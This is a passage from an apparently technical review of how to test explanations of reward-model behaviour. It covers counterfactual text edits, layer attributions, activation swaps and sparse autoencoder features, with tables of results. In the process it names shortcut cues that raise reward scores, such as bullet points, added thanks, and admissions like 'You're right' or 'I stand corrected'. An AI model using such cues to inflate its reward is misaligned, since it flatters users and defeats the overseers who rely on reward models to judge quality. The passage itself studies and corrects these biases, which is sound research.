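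Editing in both directions helps check such cases. If a behaviour adds a fixed bonus, adding and removing it should change the score by similar amounts. For a question about how many legs a MacBook has, adding an explanation of the context to one response raised its score by 5.56 points, while removing the explanation from the other response lowered its score by 0.33. Both edits count as successes, but the difference in size suggests that the first changed much more than the named behaviour. For the bullet points on RM-Mistral-7B, the changes were +1.21 and −0.78, which fits a fixed formatting bonus much better.

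He and colleagues do not break down their success rates by behaviour, so the table doesn't show whether explanations about lists survive more often than explanations about hedging. They also use behaviours that passed both edits to retrain the reward models, by adding the behaviour to a rejected response and training the model to still score the better response higher. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to shortcuts, this raised FsfairX from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of general preference data. The advantage over general data was 2.5 points for RM-Mistral-7B but only 0.4 for Skywork-V2. These gains indirectly support the explanations, since training against a behaviour that didn't influence the model's scores should have had little effect.

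### Attributions to layers

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compares attributions with interventions inside a reward model. Each layer adds one vector to the hidden state from its attention step and another from a small feed-forward network, or MLP. The score is a linear function of the final hidden state, so it splits into a sum:

$$r = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{attn}_{\ell} + \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{mlp}_{\ell}\right) + b$$

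Here $\mathbf{h}_{\text{embed}}$ is the embedding of the last token, and $\mathbf{w}$ absorbs a final rescaling step. Each term is an attribution to one component of the model, so it doesn't identify which words in the response mattered.

To test these attributions, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred response, replaced one component's output with its output for the rejected response, and measured the change in score. Repeating this for all 64 components of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 30 minutes on one high-end GPU, and the comparison used only one response pair per quality dimension. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of the attribution and the size of the change:

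| Response pair | Skywork, 8B | ArmoRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Mean | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Nadaf concludes that linear attribution doesn't predict causal importance. The correlations use absolute values, so a negative correlation means that components with large attributions tended to have small effects, not that the attributions had the wrong sign. On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's last MLP had the largest attribution, at 5.60 points, but swapping it barely changed the score. Swapping the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points.

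Some disagreement is inevitable because the two methods measure different things. The attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final hidden state, while a swap also includes what later layers do with the component's output. For example, the first MLP may add little directly, but every later layer depends on it. Nadaf also attributes disagreement to parallel paths, which can compensate when a late MLP changes.

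The swap itself is also a questionable standard. Swapping the model's entire internal state would produce the rejected response's score, so the score would change by the margin between the two responses, which averaged 6.4 points on the helpfulness pairs. A change of 30 points from swapping one component suggests that the swap created a state unlike that of either response.

This can happen because the software copies activations by position. The 40th token might be "Canberra" in one response and a comma in the other, so the first MLP's output for the comma would end up at the position of "Canberra". If the responses differ in length, the copying stops at the end of the shorter one.

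The last point could produce the main result. The output of the last MLP affects the score only at the final token. If the rejected response is shorter, copying never reaches that position in the preferred response, so swapping the last MLP has no effect, however important that MLP is. If the rejected response is longer, the final position receives an activation from the middle of the rejected response. Nadaf says this way of copying is correct for responses that share a prompt. Nadaf also offers a separate tool for detecting unnatural internal states, but the comparison used the ordinary swap.

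In language models that generate text, attributions can agree better with measured effects. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to edit a model's activations so that its next-token predictions changed as if the prompt had contained a suggestion, or had lacked one. They used integrated gradients to attribute the result to the edit at each token, then switched off selected edits one at a time. The median rank correlation between an edit's attribution and the effect of switching it off was 0.58 in one model and 0.68 in another.

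Neither model in this case was a reward model. The attribution and the test also matched, since both measured the effect of an edit as it shrinks to zero. The test was fairly easy, too. Each correlation covered ten edits, five with the largest attributions and five chosen at random, and edit size alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53.

Im and colleagues also found that copying internal states closely doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Training the network to reproduce the activations from the other prompt recovered 20.4% of the change in one model's predictions, compared with 47.8% for training it on the predictions directly. In the other model, matching the activations gave worse predictions than making no edit.

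Swapping activations between two texts is a fair test of a claim about a component only if the texts' tokens line up position by position. An auditor could use two versions of a response that differ in one word and have the same number of tokens, such as "Canberra, I think" and "Canberra, I know", provided "think" and "know" are each a single token. The auditor could then compare each component's effect on the score with the effect of the whole edit. An ordinary text edit is a better test of claims about words, because the model computes all its activations from a text that someone could have written.

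The paper also reports, in separate places, the two sets of results needed for a small test of cues. Nadaf extracted internal directions for concepts such as verbosity and confidence, and measured their alignment with the reward direction $\mathbf{w}$. A positive alignment predicts that more of the concept raises the score. Nadaf also edited responses to make them longer or more confident while keeping the content the same. The effects of these edits appear below as the mean change in score divided by the standard deviation of that change.

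| Cue | Skywork: alignment | Skywork: effect of text edit | ArmoRM: alignment | ArmoRM: effect of text edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length or verbosity | +0.32 | −1.13 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | +0.26 | −2.08 | +0.06 | +2.40 |

Both internal directions predict the wrong sign for Skywork and the right sign for ArmoRM. The text edits cover only three pairs for length and two for confidence, so this illustrates the scoring procedure more than it establishes a result. Another reason to doubt what Skywork's directions represent is that those for hedging and confidence both align positively with the reward, although they should be roughly opposite. Both may reflect some general feature of well-developed text.

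Adding a concept's direction to Skywork's hidden state raised the reward almost linearly. But only the text edits test whether the direction represents the concept it is named after, because moving the hidden state along any direction that aligns with $\mathbf{w}$ tends to raise the score.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

People or language models name each feature of a sparse autoencoder after the texts that activate it. When the autoencoder works on the final layer, a feature with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and activation $f_i$ directly contributes approximately $f_i\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{d}_i$ to the reward. A name such as "formatting" implies a prediction that researchers can test by editing the text.

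Most work on reward models uses these features for other purposes. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on top of them. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the model's overall benchmark score from 73.6 to 68.4, so the pretrained features help it judge responses, but this doesn't show that their names are accurate. *SteerRM* (2026) uses features to reduce biases, including formatting bias, in existing reward models. *SAFER* keeps the features rated most relevant to safety, which is a judgement about what each feature seems to represent.

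Researchers have used text edits to test some features of an older preference model, a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They used a gradient-based estimate to shortlist 300 of about 32,000 features in a layer, then removed each one from the hidden state to measure its actual effect on the reward.

The researchers then wrote new responses to test their interpretations of the features. One group of features responded to exchanges of thanks. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward considerably, as those features predicted. Another group responded to admissions of error, and responses containing "You're right" and "I stand corrected" also scored higher. Features for web addresses predicted a penalty, and the model scored an answer containing a made-up address below an unrelated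 fact about Paris.

The rewards changed in the predicted directions, but the features explained only part of the changes. Removing the features for thanks from the hidden state lowered the reward of the edited answers, but usually not as far as the original answer's reward. The same happened with the admissions of error. For web addresses, removing even the five most important features still left a difference between the edited and original rewards. Some of the remaining effect may come from related features, since one repetition penalty also involved a second feature for punctuation after repeated text.

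The edits also changed more than the named feature. Deleting a phrase can also delete a full stop, and this model gave higher scores to answers with final punctuation. Comparing the autoencoder's features before and after an edit can help check for this by showing which other reward-related features changed.

These tests don't give a hit rate either, because nobody counted successes and failures over a random sample of features. The researchers selected features that looked interesting, working from the 2,000 or so response pairs with the largest margins. Edits did not confirm the features for film titles and famous names.
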